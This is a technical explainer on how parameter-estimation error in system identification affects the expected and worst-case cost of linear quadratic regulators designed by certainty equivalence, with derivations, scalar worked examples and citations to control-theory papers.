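# Estimation error in learned controllers: how uncertainty in fitted parameters affects expected and worst-case performance

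## Fitting a model and designing a controller from it

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. Examples include a thermostat and the software that levels an aircraft or sets the cooling in a data centre. Designers usually start from a model, a set of equations that predicts how the system will respond to each action. If physics leaves some constants in those equations unknown, engineers estimate them from experiments and compute the best controller for the fitted model. The estimation step is called system identification. The wider field of adaptive control, which tunes controllers to uncertain or changing systems, dates from the 1960s, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026).

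The estimates are never exact, because the recordings are finite and noisy, so a controller computed from them is optimal for a system slightly different from the real one. The effect of this error on performance can be calculated exactly when the system is linear and the cost is quadratic. Most real problems are less restricted, but Recht (2018) points out in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that many systems are close to linear over the range in which people operate them, and that engineers work hard to make them so.

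### The linear quadratic regulator

The state of a system at time t is a list of n numbers, xₜ, that describes its condition: temperatures, say, or positions and velocities. The input uₜ is a list of m numbers that the controller chooses. The noise wₜ stands for random disturbances, with mean zero, covariance matrix W, and no dependence between one step and the next. In a linear system the next state is

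xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B describes what the input does to it.

The target state is zero. The cost of each step is xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, where the superscript T marks a transpose and the designer chooses the positive definite matrices Q and R. A larger Q penalises deviation from the target more heavily, and a larger R penalises control effort more heavily. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem is to find the rule for choosing inputs that minimises the long-run average cost when the controller can measure the whole state.

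A fixed sequence of inputs, chosen in advance, is open-loop control. It cannot react to disturbances. A feedback rule can, and for LQR the best feedback rule is as simple as one could hope: uₜ = K xₜ, with a constant matrix K that engineers call the gain. Putting this rule into the system equation gives the closed loop, the system together with its controller:

xₜ₊₁ = (A + BK) xₜ + wₜ

The closed loop is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below one, in which case the effects of disturbances decay geometrically. Otherwise, they accumulate. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) note in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average cost is finite if and only if the closed loop is stable. The system can be unstable without its controller, as long as some K stabilizes it.

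To find the best K for known A and B, suppose that the future cost of starting from state x, over and above the long-run average, has the form xᵀPx for some positive definite matrix P. Choosing input u costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu now and leads to the state Ax + Bu + w, whose expected future cost is (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) plus a noise term, tr(PW), that does not depend on u. (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

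K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

For the supposition to be consistent, the cost before the step has to equal xᵀPx again. That condition is the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA

The Riccati equation has exactly one positive definite solution, P, which standard software finds quickly. The best average cost is then tr(PW). Noise raises this cost, but K does not depend on W, so the best response to a given state is the same at any noise level.

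P can also be used to prove stability. Without noise, xᵀPx decreases at every step by exactly that step's cost, so it is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease guarantees stability. Solving the Riccati equation therefore gives a controller that is both optimal and stabilizing, but only for the A and B used in the equation.

### Fitting A and B by least squares

Suppose an engineer has recorded N transitions. Each one pairs a state and input with the state that followed. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the recorded states and inputs, xₜ stacked on uₜ, and let X₊ be the matrix whose columns are the states that followed. If E collects the noise, the system equation for the whole record is X₊ = [A B] Z + E. Least squares picks the matrices Â and B̂ that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors:

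[Â B̂] = X₊Zᵀ (ZZᵀ)⁻¹

Substituting for X₊ shows what is wrong with the estimate:

[Â B̂] − [A B] = E Zᵀ (ZZᵀ)⁻¹

The error is the noise, passed through a matrix that depends only on the recorded states and inputs. Write θ for the list of all unknown parameters, the columns of [A B] stacked one on another, and θ̂ for its estimate. The columns of E are independent, each with covariance W. Treating Z as fixed, the covariance of θ̂ works out as

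Σ = (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ ⊗ W

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The factor W represents the noise in each state's equation. The factor (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ is large for any combination of state and input that the experiment barely explored. In the extreme case where a controller applies exactly u = Kx throughout the experiment, the input never varies independently of the state, so ZZᵀ has no inverse and no amount of data can separate A from B. This is why identification experiments usually add random inputs. Data that excite every direction enough are called persistently exciting.

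For example, take an uncontrolled scalar system xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + wₜ with |a| below one and unit noise. After T steps ZZᵀ is roughly T/(1 − a²), so by the formula the variance of the estimate should be about (1 − a²)/T. Mann and Wald proved that this is the limiting variance, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) uses their result to introduce the subject. The variance at a = 0.99 is about 46 times smaller than at a = 0.3, because a system close to instability reaches larger states relative to the noise, which makes a easier to estimate.

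The derivation has a gap because it held Z fixed, but the states in Z contain earlier noise, so Z and E are not independent. Because the full estimator is hard to analyse, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) proved their bounds in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* for an estimator that keeps only the last transition of each independent run and discards the rest. For practical use they recommended a bootstrap, which simulates fresh data from the fitted model, refits, and records how far the new estimates scatter. Later work, which Tsiamis and colleagues survey, also gives finite-sample bounds for a single long recording.

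### Three descriptions of the remaining uncertainty

The Fisher information measures how much information the data contain about each parameter direction. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true parameters, which for this system equals E[ZZᵀ] ⊗ W⁻¹, where E[·] is the expectation over repeated experiments. The inverse of the Fisher information is Σ with ZZᵀ replaced by its expected value. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than this inverse. Information from independent experiments adds, so N experiments provide N times the information of one, and the typical error shrinks as 1/√N.

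The posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values given the data, avoids the problem of dependence between Z and E. Each recorded transition contributes to the likelihood a Gaussian factor whose exponent is quadratic in θ, and a product of such factors is Gaussian in θ however the states were generated. *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning* (Umenberger, Schön and colleagues, 2019) shows that with a flat prior the posterior is exactly normal, with mean θ̂ and the least squares covariance. The supplement to *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* (2018) has the corresponding derivation for a general noise covariance. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the posterior is still Gaussian, but the estimate becomes regularised least squares, which penalises large entries of A and B. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable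 Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (Treven, Curi and colleagues, 2020) shows that ZZᵀ + λI then replaces ZZᵀ, where λ sets the strength of the prior. This sum always has an inverse, even when the experiment was poor.

A confidence set is a region that contains the true parameters with a stated probability. Here its natural shape is an ellipsoid:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) ≤ c

The ellipsoid is long in the directions where the data give little information. Under the posterior, the constant c that sets its size is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are parameters. For two parameters and 95 per cent probability, c is 5.99. A guarantee that holds for a fixed true system over repeated experiments requires a larger c. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses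 16(d + log(2/δ)) for d parameters and failure probability δ, once there are enough experiments. For two parameters and 95 per cent, this is 91, which makes the ellipsoid's axes almost four times as long. Much of the difference is slack in the proof rather than real uncertainty, but a designer who guards against everything in the set still gives up performance because of it.

### Certainty equivalence

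The nominal model uses the fitted values Â and B̂ and does not account for their uncertainty. Certainty equivalence means solving the Riccati equation for this model and applying the resulting gain, K̂, to the real system. Recht calls this nominal control. *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (2025) analyses the adaptive version, in which the algorithm refits the model at every step and treats each new estimate as exact and permanent.

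When the noise is Gaussian, least squares gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the model. *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that plugging a maximum likelihood estimate into the formula for the best controller gives the maximum likelihood estimate of that controller. But the calculation doesn't use Σ, so two engineers with the same Â and B̂ get the same gain, even if one had ten transitions and the other ten thousand.

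The excess cost of K̂ is its average cost on the real system minus that of the best gain for that system. For small estimation errors, the excess cost is proportional to the square of the error. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) gives a recent proof, which applies only when the estimate is within a certain radius of the true parameters. That radius depends on the true system, which the designer does not know.

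### A scalar example

A system with one state and one input can show what can happen outside that radius. Let a = 1.05, so that the state grows by 5 per cent a step without control, and let b = 1 with noise of variance 1. Let the cost be x² + 1000u². Recht uses the same weights in a toy model of data-centre cooling, where they represent expensive power.

With these numbers the Riccati equation reduces to a quadratic in a single unknown p:

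p² + (999 − 1000a²) p − 1000 = 0

The gain is −ap/(1000 + p), and since the noise variance is 1, the lowest possible average cost is p. For the true a = 1.05, the solution is p = 112.4 and the gain is −0.1061, which gives a closed-loop coefficient of 0.9439.

Now suppose the experiment yields â = 1.01, with b exactly right. The Riccati equation for the nominal model gives p = 43.9, so the predicted average cost is well under half the lowest achievable on the real system. The design gain is −0.0425, which is small because the nominal system grows by only 1 per cent a step and control effort is penalised heavily. With this gain, the nominal model has a closed-loop coefficient of 0.9675 and is comfortably stable. On the real system the coefficient is 1.05 − 0.0425 = 1.0075, so the closed loop is unstable and the average cost is infinite.

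An error of the same size in the other direction does far less harm:

| Estimate of a | Design gain | Predicted cost | True closed loop | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.0425 | 43.9 | 1.0075 | infinite |
| 1.05 (exact) | −0.1061 | 112.4 | 0.9439 | 112.4 |
| 1.09 | −0.1773 | 194.2 | 0.8727 | 136 |

Overestimating *a* by 0.04 makes the controller act too aggressively and adds about 21 per cent to the cost. Underestimating it by 0.04 leaves the controller unable to stabilize the system, even though the predicted cost is lower.

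The failure also takes time to become apparent. If the system starts from rest, the variance of its state after ten steps is 10.7, while the nominal model predicts 7.6. That difference would be hard to detect in a single noisy run. After a thousand steps the variance is about 220 million.

An estimate of 1.01 would not be unusual. In an experiment of 19 steps that starts from rest, with random inputs of variance 1, the Fisher information about a is roughly 654. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.039, so the estimate is about one standard deviation low. Any estimate below about 1.016 leads to an unstable closed loop, which happens nearly one time in five if the error is normally distributed with this standard deviation. The risk falls quickly with longer experiments, because the state of an unstable system grows and each new transition gives more information about a than the last.

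Dean and colleagues saw the same failure in simulation. Their system had three weakly coupled states, each growing by about 1 per cent a step, and the same thousandfold penalty on effort. After 60 experimental runs of six steps each, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of 100 repetitions. In the other cases the design calculation gave no sign of the problem, though a separate check for robust stability could have revealed it. Recht reports similar results but adds that nominal (certainty-equivalent) control seems to work quite well in industrial practice. In 2018 he listed as an open problem finding reasonable conditions under which it stabilises the system.

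No method can be best on every system. He and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that ignores the data, which has zero excess cost if it happens to be optimal for the true system but may perform very badly on others. A designer therefore has to decide how to handle the other systems that the data leave plausible, and there are four main responses. Certainty equivalence designs for the fitted values alone. Worst-case design chooses the gain that performs best under the least favourable model in the confidence set, which in the scalar example means stronger feedback than â = 1.01 would suggest. Average-case design chooses the gain with the lowest average cost over a distribution of plausible models, and is called domain randomisation when engineers sample many models and optimise one controller for all of them. Targeted data collection reduces the uncertainty itself, using experiments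 whose inputs shrink the parameter errors to which the control cost is most sensitive.

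## How parameter covariance turns into control cost

The parameter covariance Σ describes how far Â and B̂ are likely to be from the true matrices. Two calculations convert it into a control cost. The one-step calculation fixes the current state and a candidate input, then averages the cost of the next state over the models that are plausible given the data. It helps a controller choose its input. The excess-cost calculation fixes the real system and treats the controller as uncertain, since a different recording would have led to a different estimate and gain. It measures how much estimation error adds to the cost of a finished controller. Both results are the trace of a matrix times Σ, but the matrices are different.

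### The expected cost of one step

Let x be the current state, u a candidate input, and z the vector x stacked on u. Let the cost remaining after this step be x₊ᵀPx₊, where x₊ is the next state and P is a fixed positive definite matrix, such as the Riccati solution of the nominal model. If D = [A B] − [Â B̂] is the parameter error, then x₊ = Âx + B̂u + Dz + w, where Âx + B̂u is the nominal prediction and w is the noise.

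With a flat prior, D has mean zero and covariance Σ = (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ ⊗ W. The vector Dz therefore has mean zero, and its covariance is W multiplied by a single number, zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹z. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

E[x₊ᵀPx₊] = (Âx + B̂u)ᵀP(Âx + B̂u) + tr(PW) + tr(PW) · zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹z

A designer who treats the estimates as exact includes only the first two terms. The last term is the penalty for parameter uncertainty, which is never negative. Its size depends on how well the experiment covered the given combination of state and input. Averaged over the recorded points, zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹z equals (n + m)/N exactly, so with six parameters per row and 60 recorded transitions, the penalty averages a tenth of the noise cost. For a state and input far outside the recorded range, it can be many times the noise cost.

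Unlike the noise term, the uncertainty penalty depends on u, so it changes the best gain. Splitting it into blocks shows how:

zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹z = xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x + (u − Kₑx)ᵀ Vₑ⁻¹ (u − Kₑx)

X holds the recorded states, Kₑ is the gain that best fits the recorded inputs as a linear function of those states, and Vₑ is the residual sum of squares of this fit. The penalty is smallest at u = Kₑx, where the controller follows the pattern of the recorded inputs. If the experiment used random inputs unrelated to the state, Kₑ is close to zero and caution means smaller inputs. If a human operator or an older controller was running the system, caution means staying near the inputs they would have applied, which may be large.

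*Optimizing the Execution of Dynamic Robot Movements with Learning Control* (Koç, Maeda and Peters, 2018) uses this mechanism to teach a robot arm table tennis strokes. The method replaces the products BᵀPB, BᵀPA and AᵀPA in the Riccati recursion with their expected values, each of which is the nominal product plus a sum of parameter covariances weighted by P. The paper's second reason for minimising an expected cost is that doing so lowers a bound on the probability that the tracking error grows from one attempt to the next. By Markov's inequality, that probability is at most the expected new squared error divided by the old squared error.

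### A cautious input in numbers

A noise-free system with one state and one input follows x₊ = ax + bu, where a is known and the cost is x₊². Given the data, b has mean 1 and standard deviation s. Certainty equivalence treats b as 1 and sets u = −ax, so the predicted cost is 0. The next state is (1 − b)ax, so the expected cost is s²a²x².

For a general input u = −k·ax, the expected cost is

a²x² [(1 − k)² + k²s²]

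The best choice is k = 1/(1 + s²), and the cost is then a²x² · s²/(1 + s²).

| Standard deviation of b | Predicted cost | Certainty-equivalent input | Cautious input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

(The entries are multiples of a²x².) At s = 0.5 the cautious input costs a fifth less than the certainty-equivalent input, a modest saving, since the designer knows b to within about 50 per cent. The certainty-equivalent prediction of zero cost is much further off than the input is. At s = 1 the certainty-equivalent input costs a²x² on average, the same as no input. As s grows further, the cost of the certainty-equivalent input rises without limit, while the cautious input approaches zero and its cost approaches a²x².

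If a = 1 and s = 0.5, the certainty-equivalent input has a 4.6 per cent probability of leaving the state further from the target than it began, compared with 2.4 per cent for the cautious input. Markov's inequality gives only a loose upper bound of 20 per cent for the cautious input.

*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) compares two control rules when the input gain b has mean μ and variance σ² and the input carries a penalty U. Certainty equivalence gives the input −aμx/(U + μ²), and the cautious rule gives −aμx/(U + σ² + μ²), so σ² acts exactly like an additional input penalty. The paper also describes a drawback of the cautious rule that control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. When b is very uncertain, the cautious input is small and reveals little about b, so the uncertainty persists. With a = x = 1, U = 0, unit noise, and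 b of mean 1 and variance 9, the cautious input is −0.1, and observing its effect reduces the variance only to 8.3. The certainty-equivalent input of −1 would reduce it to 0.9. The cautious rule is optimal if only one step remains. Over two or more steps, a larger input can lower the total expected cost by revealing more about b, a benefit the one-step penalty leaves out.

He and colleagues measured how much this kind of caution helps in a similar problem, where the unknown gain θ is known to lie between 0 and 2 and is observed once with unit noise. Certainty equivalence had an average excess cost of 0.178. Adding an input penalty that shrinks as information accumulates reduced this to 0.173, and tuning the penalty to the range reduced it to 0.163. A controller that averaged over the whole range reached 0.039, against a theoretical minimum of 0.038. Most of the improvement probably came from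 using the range, because a single observation often gives θ the wrong sign, which an input penalty cannot correct.

### Carrying the penalty over many steps

The one-step formula is exact because the next state is linear in the parameters. Predictions several steps ahead involve products of parameters, so the formula is no longer exact. In *Local Sensitivity Analysis for Kernel-Regularized ARX Predictors in Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Liu and Jansson (2026) study a controller that plans several outputs ahead from past inputs and outputs. They linearise the predictor around the estimate and obtain a penalty tr(JᵀQJ·Σ), where J is the derivative of the predicted outputs with respect to the parameters. This requires dropping a cross term, which they justify only close to the estimate, and with less confidence when regularisation biases the estimate.

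Another way is to apply the one-step formula repeatedly. In *Direct Data Driven Natural Gradient Descent for Control* (2026), each step adds an additional multiple of W to the covariance of the closed-loop state, in proportion to a weighted trace of the current covariance. Average-case designs can include this term when computing a gain. But the recursion treats the parameter error as if it were drawn anew at each step, independent of the state it multiplies. The real error stays the same, so its effects compound.

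A fixed parameter error can increase the expected squared state far more than an error redrawn at each step. Suppose the closed-loop coefficient of a noise-free one-state system is normally distributed with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. Over 20 steps, the nominal model shrinks the squared state to 0.015 of its starting value. If the error is redrawn independently at each step, the expected factor is 0.82²⁰, or 0.019. If one error persists throughout, the expected factor is about 15, and nearly all of it comes from the few plausible systems that are unstable.

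### The excess cost of a finished controller

Now let K be the best gain for the true system, P the true system's Riccati solution, and K̂ the gain that the designer computed from the estimate. Completing the square in the Riccati equation gives, for any state and input,

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu) = xᵀPx + (u − Kx)ᵀ(R + BᵀPB)(u − Kx)

Set u = K̂x and average over a long run. If K̂ stabilises the system, xᵀPx has the same average before and after a step, once the noise has contributed its tr(PW). These averages cancel, and since tr(PW) is the best achievable cost, what is left is the excess cost:

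J(K̂) − J(K) = tr( S_K̂ (K̂ − K)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (K̂ − K) )

S_K̂ is the long-run covariance of the state under K̂. Mania and colleagues build their analysis on this exact identity, which they take from earlier work by Fazel and colleagues. In the earlier scalar example, where the true a is 1.05, an estimate of 1.09 gives a gain error of 0.0712, R + BᵀPB is 1112, and the state variance under K̂ is 4.19. The product 0.0712² × 1112 × 4.19 is 23.7, the gap between the true cost of 136 and the optimum of 112.4.

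The gain error appears squared, so a small error in K̂ has no first-order effect on cost. This is because K minimises the cost on the true system and the slope at a minimum is zero, as *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) verifies for LQR. Parameter errors affect the cost only through the gain, so they have no first-order effect either. The true parameters, however, do have a first-order effect on the cost itself. If the true a is slightly larger than the designer believed, the cost on the real system rises in proportion to the difference, because the system is harder to control even with the best gain.

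To express the excess cost in terms of the parameter error δ = θ̂ − θ, replace K̂ − K by its linear approximation, the derivative of the gain times δ, and replace S_K̂ by S_K, the state covariance under the best gain. Both replacements change the result only at third order. This gives

J(K̂) − J(K) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, define the sensitivity matrix H as the second derivative of the excess cost with respect to the parameters used for design. For a single parameter, with K̇ the derivative of the gain, their formula for LQR is

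H = 2 tr( (R + BᵀPB) K̇ S_K K̇ᵀ )

Each factor reflects a different cause of sensitivity. K̇ is large when the optimal gain changes quickly with the model, R + BᵀPB is large when an input error adds a lot to the control cost, and S_K is large when the closed loop damps disturbances slowly, so the controller acts on large states for longer.

In the scalar example the gain falls by 1.75 for each unit of increase in â and rises by 0.091 for each unit of increase in b̂. The sensitivity matrix for the pair (a, b) is then

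H ≈ [ 62,600  −3,240 ; −3,240  167 ]

An error in a raises the control cost about 375 times as much as an equal error in b. Two parameters determine a single gain, so some combinations of errors leave the gain unchanged, and the determinant of H is therefore zero. For example, overestimating a by 0.01 and b by 0.19 together barely raises the cost. In larger systems, n(n + m) parameters determine only nm gain entries, so errors along at least n² directions in parameter space have no second-order effect on the cost.

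### The average and the worst case

If the estimate is unbiased with covariance Σ, averaging the quadratic form gives

expected excess cost ≈ ½ tr(HΣ)

If the estimate has a bias β, the average excess cost increases by ½ βᵀHβ. A regularised estimator has some bias but a smaller Σ, so it lowers the average excess cost when the reduction in ½ tr(HΣ) is larger than ½ βᵀHβ. With N independent experiments, Σ is close to F⁻¹/N, where F is the Fisher information from one experiment. Lee and colleagues show that N times the expected excess cost of certainty equivalence tends to ½ tr(H·F⁻¹). Once there are enough data, half of this limit, divided by N, is a lower bound on the worst excess cost near the true system for any method.

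A worst-case designer looks instead for the most expensive error in the confidence ellipsoid δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ r². Substituting δ = Σ^½ v turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius r, and the maximum of a quadratic form over a ball is the squared radius times the largest eigenvalue. So

worst-case excess cost ≈ ½ r² λ_max(HΣ)

The average cost increase depends on the sum of the eigenvalues of HΣ, while the worst case depends only on the largest. HΣ is not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix Σ^½HΣ^½.

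Suppose there are three parameters and the eigenvalues of HΣ are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. The expected excess cost is ½ × 0.12 = 0.06. For 95 per cent confidence in three dimensions, r² is 7.81, so the worst-case excess cost is ½ × 7.81 × 0.1 = 0.39, about 6.5 times the expected cost. Much of this gap comes from the shape of the confidence set. If the errors are Gaussian, 95 per cent of them produce an excess cost below about 0.20, half the worst case over the 95 per cent ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is wide enough to contain errors in all three directions together, but the worst case puts all of the error in the direction with eigenvalue 0.1.

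The constant r² also grows with the number of parameters, including those that don't affect the gain. A system with three states and one input has 12 parameters, but its gain has only three entries. The 95 per cent ellipsoid for all 12 parameters has r² = 21.0, although only three directions affect the gain, and r² = 7.81 would be enough for those. Finite-sample theory gives larger constants. With the one that Fujinami and colleagues use, r² is 107 for three parameters at 95 per cent, and the worst case in the example rises from 0.39 to 5.35. The quadratic approximation may well be inaccurate at that radius, so the figure is hard to interpret as a cost.

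### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The scalar example has an exact answer for every value of â, with b known, so it can show how far ½ δᵀHδ holds:

| Error in â | Quadratic approximation | Exact excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 50.1 | infinite |
| −0.03 | 28.2 | 217 |
| −0.02 | 12.5 | 29.6 |
| −0.01 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| +0.01 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| +0.02 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| +0.03 | 28.2 | 15.3 |
| +0.04 | 50.1 | 23.7 |

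The true excess cost is asymmetric in the error, unlike the quadratic approximation, because S_K̂ is much larger than S_K when the gain is too weak and smaller when it is too strong. At an error of 0.01 in either direction, the approximation is within about 30 per cent of the true value and close to the average of the two sides. At 0.03, it is too low by a factor of nearly eight when the gain is too weak and too high by a factor of almost two when it is too strong.

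Mania and colleagues give a sufficient condition for K̂ to stabilise the system. In the scalar case with b = 1, the condition requires the gain error to be less than half the distance between the optimal closed-loop coefficient and 1. That distance is 0.056 here, so the condition allows a gain error of up to 0.028, which corresponds to an error of about 0.016 in â. The closed loop remains stable down to an error of −0.034 in â, so the condition is conservative by a factor of about two. It is a fairly good guide to the range in which the quadratic is usable.

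No single error radius works for all systems. Mania and colleagues show this with a = 1 and a small input gain b = ε. Reducing b by ε gives b = 0, a system no controller can influence, so the range of tolerable errors shrinks to zero as ε does. If the estimate of b has the wrong sign, the controller pushes the state away from the target.

The covariance alone therefore doesn't determine whether ½ tr(HΣ) is a reasonable forecast. After the 19-step experiment on the scalar system, the standard deviation of â is 0.039 and the formula predicts an expected excess cost of 48, about 43 per cent of the optimum. Yet nearly one estimate in five gives an unstable closed loop. Reducing the expected excess cost to 1 per cent of the optimum requires a standard deviation of 0.006, which takes 52 steps of the same experiment according to the Fisher information. The stability limit is then more than five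 standard deviations away, and the formula applies to nearly every estimate.

The quadratic approximation is more reliable with few samples when the system is stable without control. He and colleagues also use the quadratic form in the gain error, with S_K in place of S_K̂. They compared it with the exact excess cost in simulations of one-state systems with a and b between 0.1 and 0.9, using only 20 samples. The two followed similar patterns across the range, and both rose steeply where b was near 0 and a near 1.

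### Why the nominal cost is too low

A designer who has settled on a gain usually wants to know what it will cost. The nominal answer is its cost on the fitted model. For one state this cost has a simple form, which *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning* (2017) uses to give an automatic tuning method a realistic picture of how cost depends on gain. With noise variance v and a closed-loop coefficient a + bK of magnitude below one, the long-run variance of the state is v/(1 − (a + bK)²), so

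J = v (Q + RK²) / (1 − (a + bK)²)

For fixed K, this function is convex in a and b throughout the stable region and goes to infinity at the boundary of that region. By Jensen's inequality, its average over any distribution of a and b is at least its value at the mean. The nominal cost is therefore too low on average, even when the estimate is unbiased.

The gain that is optimal at a = 1.05 has a nominal cost of 112.4. If the true value is equally likely to be 1.02 or 1.08, the cost is 74 in the easier system and 238 in the harder one, an average of 156. Part of this increase is unavoidable because the optimal cost is convex in a over this range. Even using the optimal gain for each system would give an average cost of 115.8. The remaining 40 is excess cost from using one gain for both systems.

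With several states the rule has exceptions. Consider a closed loop with two states, where each state's next value is 0.8 times the other state's current value plus unit-variance noise, and the cost is the sum of the squared states. The average cost is 5.56. If the coefficients could instead be 0.9 and 0.7 or 0.7 and 0.9, the cost is 5.47 in either case, slightly below the nominal figure. If they could be both 0.9 or both 0.7, the costs are 10.5 and 3.9, and their average of 7.2 is well above the nominal figure. The product of the two coefficients determines how near this system is to instability, and errors that move it towards instability raise the cost by far more than the opposite errors lower it.

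### Infinite expected cost

If the posterior for (A, B) is Gaussian, the expected long-run cost under it is infinite for every gain K, however much data there is. A Gaussian gives positive probability to every region of parameter space, including the region where K fails to stabilise the system and the long-run cost is infinite. We therefore cannot use the expected long-run cost under the posterior to rank controllers.

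von Rohr, Neumann-Brosig and Trimpe (2021), in *Probabilistic Robust Linear Quadratic Regulators with Gaussian Processes*, state the reason in this form: an untruncated normal distribution contains unstable closed loops for every choice of K. *Learning convex bounds for linear quadratic control policy synthesis* reaches the same conclusion by pointing to models in the posterior that no controller can stabilise. That argument is weaker. Stabilisation fails only for special pairs such as a = 1, b = 0, and von Rohr and colleagues note that uncontrollable pairs have probability zero under a continuous distribution, so they can't affect an average. The difficulty is that one K has to serve all the models at once.

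The expected excess cost over repeated experiments is infinite for any finite N, because there is always some probability, decreasing as N grows, that the estimate gives an unstable closed loop. Lee and colleagues expand the cost only after requiring that the controller stabilises the system, so their limit is best read as applying to the datasets for which that condition holds.

The average cost is infinite even when the unstable models are left out. Near the edge of stability the scalar cost behaves like a constant divided by the distance to the edge, and the integral of 1/distance diverges logarithmically. In the scalar example, with the optimal gain and a standard deviation of 0.039 for a, the average rises by about 51 each time the designer moves the cutoff ten times closer to the edge. Averaging the cost over a sample of stable models gives a finite number, but that number drifts upwards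 as the sample grows and occasional models land closer to the edge.

The average becomes finite if all the models stay at least a fixed distance from instability. von Rohr and colleagues truncate the posterior to a chi-squared ellipsoid and assume that at least one gain has a finite average cost over the truncated posterior. If no such gain exists, they recommend more data or more prior knowledge. The model class in *LQR for Systems with Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainties* (2026) has bounded support from the start. The average is also finite over a finite horizon, because the cost over a fixed number of steps is a polynomial in the parameters, and every polynomial has a finite average under a Gaussian. But a few unstable models may still account for almost all of that average, as the 20-step example shows.

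Each of these repairs requires choosing a confidence level, bounds or a horizon that the data don't determine. With a standard deviation of 0.039, two careful engineers could choose differently and report very different expected costs for the same gain and recording. With a standard deviation of 0.006, the unstable models lie more than nine standard deviations from the mean, so any sensible cut-off excludes them and the average is close to the quadratic prediction.

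## Treating the estimate as exact

Certainty equivalence has strong theoretical support. Once the estimation error is small enough, the excess cost shrinks as the square of the error, and other methods using the same data can reduce that excess by at most a small constant factor. Most of the disagreement is about how small the error must be for these results to hold.

### From model error to extra cost

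Mania and colleagues prove the quadratic rate by tracing the error from the model to the Riccati solution, then to the gain, and then to the cost. Let ε be an upper bound on both ‖Â − A‖ and ‖B̂ − B‖, where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Let P̂ be the Riccati solution of the nominal model, and let M = A + BK be the closed-loop matrix of the true system under its best gain K.

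Differentiating the Riccati equation shows how P̂ moves. A model error changes the closed loop by Δ = (Â − A) + (B̂ − B)K. The gain changes too, but as in the previous section this has no first-order effect. This leaves

P̂ − P ≈ Σₖ (Mᵀ)ᵏ (ΔᵀPM + MᵀPΔ) Mᵏ

with the sum running over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The model error alters the predicted cost at every future step, and the powers of M reduce the effect of later steps. If the closed loop damps disturbances slowly, the terms die out slowly and the sum is large. In the scalar example, where M is 0.9439, P̂ rises by about 1,946 for each unit of error in â.

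A first-order formula does not bound the error, because the remainder could be large. To control it, Mania and colleagues let X stand for the unknown difference P̂ − P. The amount by which P + X fails to satisfy the true system's Riccati equation is X − MᵀXM plus a term that is quadratic in X. But P + X satisfies the nominal model's Riccati equation exactly, and the two equations differ by an amount of order ε. Solving for X therefore gives the sum above, applied to something of order ε and something of order X². When ε is small, this relation has a single solution near zero, and its size is of order ε. If the cost is scaled so that the smallest eigenvalue of P is at least 1, the resulting bound is

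‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ c · τ²/(1 − γ²) · (1 + ‖A‖)² (1 + ‖P‖)² (1 + ‖B‖) (1 + ‖R⁻¹‖) · ε

Here c is a constant, and τ and γ < 1 describe how fast the closed loop settles, with ‖Mᵏ‖ ≤ τγᵏ for every k. The paper also gives a more elementary proof for controllable systems, those whose inputs can drive the state from any point to any other, and the resulting bound is sometimes tighter. For example, take two separate states that each grow by 1 per cent a step, one with input gain 1 and the other with a small input gain β. As β shrinks, the bound above grows as 1/β⁴, while the elementary one grows only as 1/β³.

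The step from P̂ to the gain uses a fact about quadratic functions. For each state x, the best input minimises uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu). The designer minimises the same expression with Â, B̂ and P̂ in it. Both functions curve upwards at least as steeply as uᵀRu, so if their gradients are close, their minimisers are close as well. Let f be a bound on ‖P̂ − P‖ that is no smaller than ε, and let Γ be one plus the largest of ‖A‖, ‖B‖, ‖P‖ and ‖K‖. If the smallest eigenvalue of R is at least 1, then

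‖K̂ − K‖ ≤ 7Γ³ f

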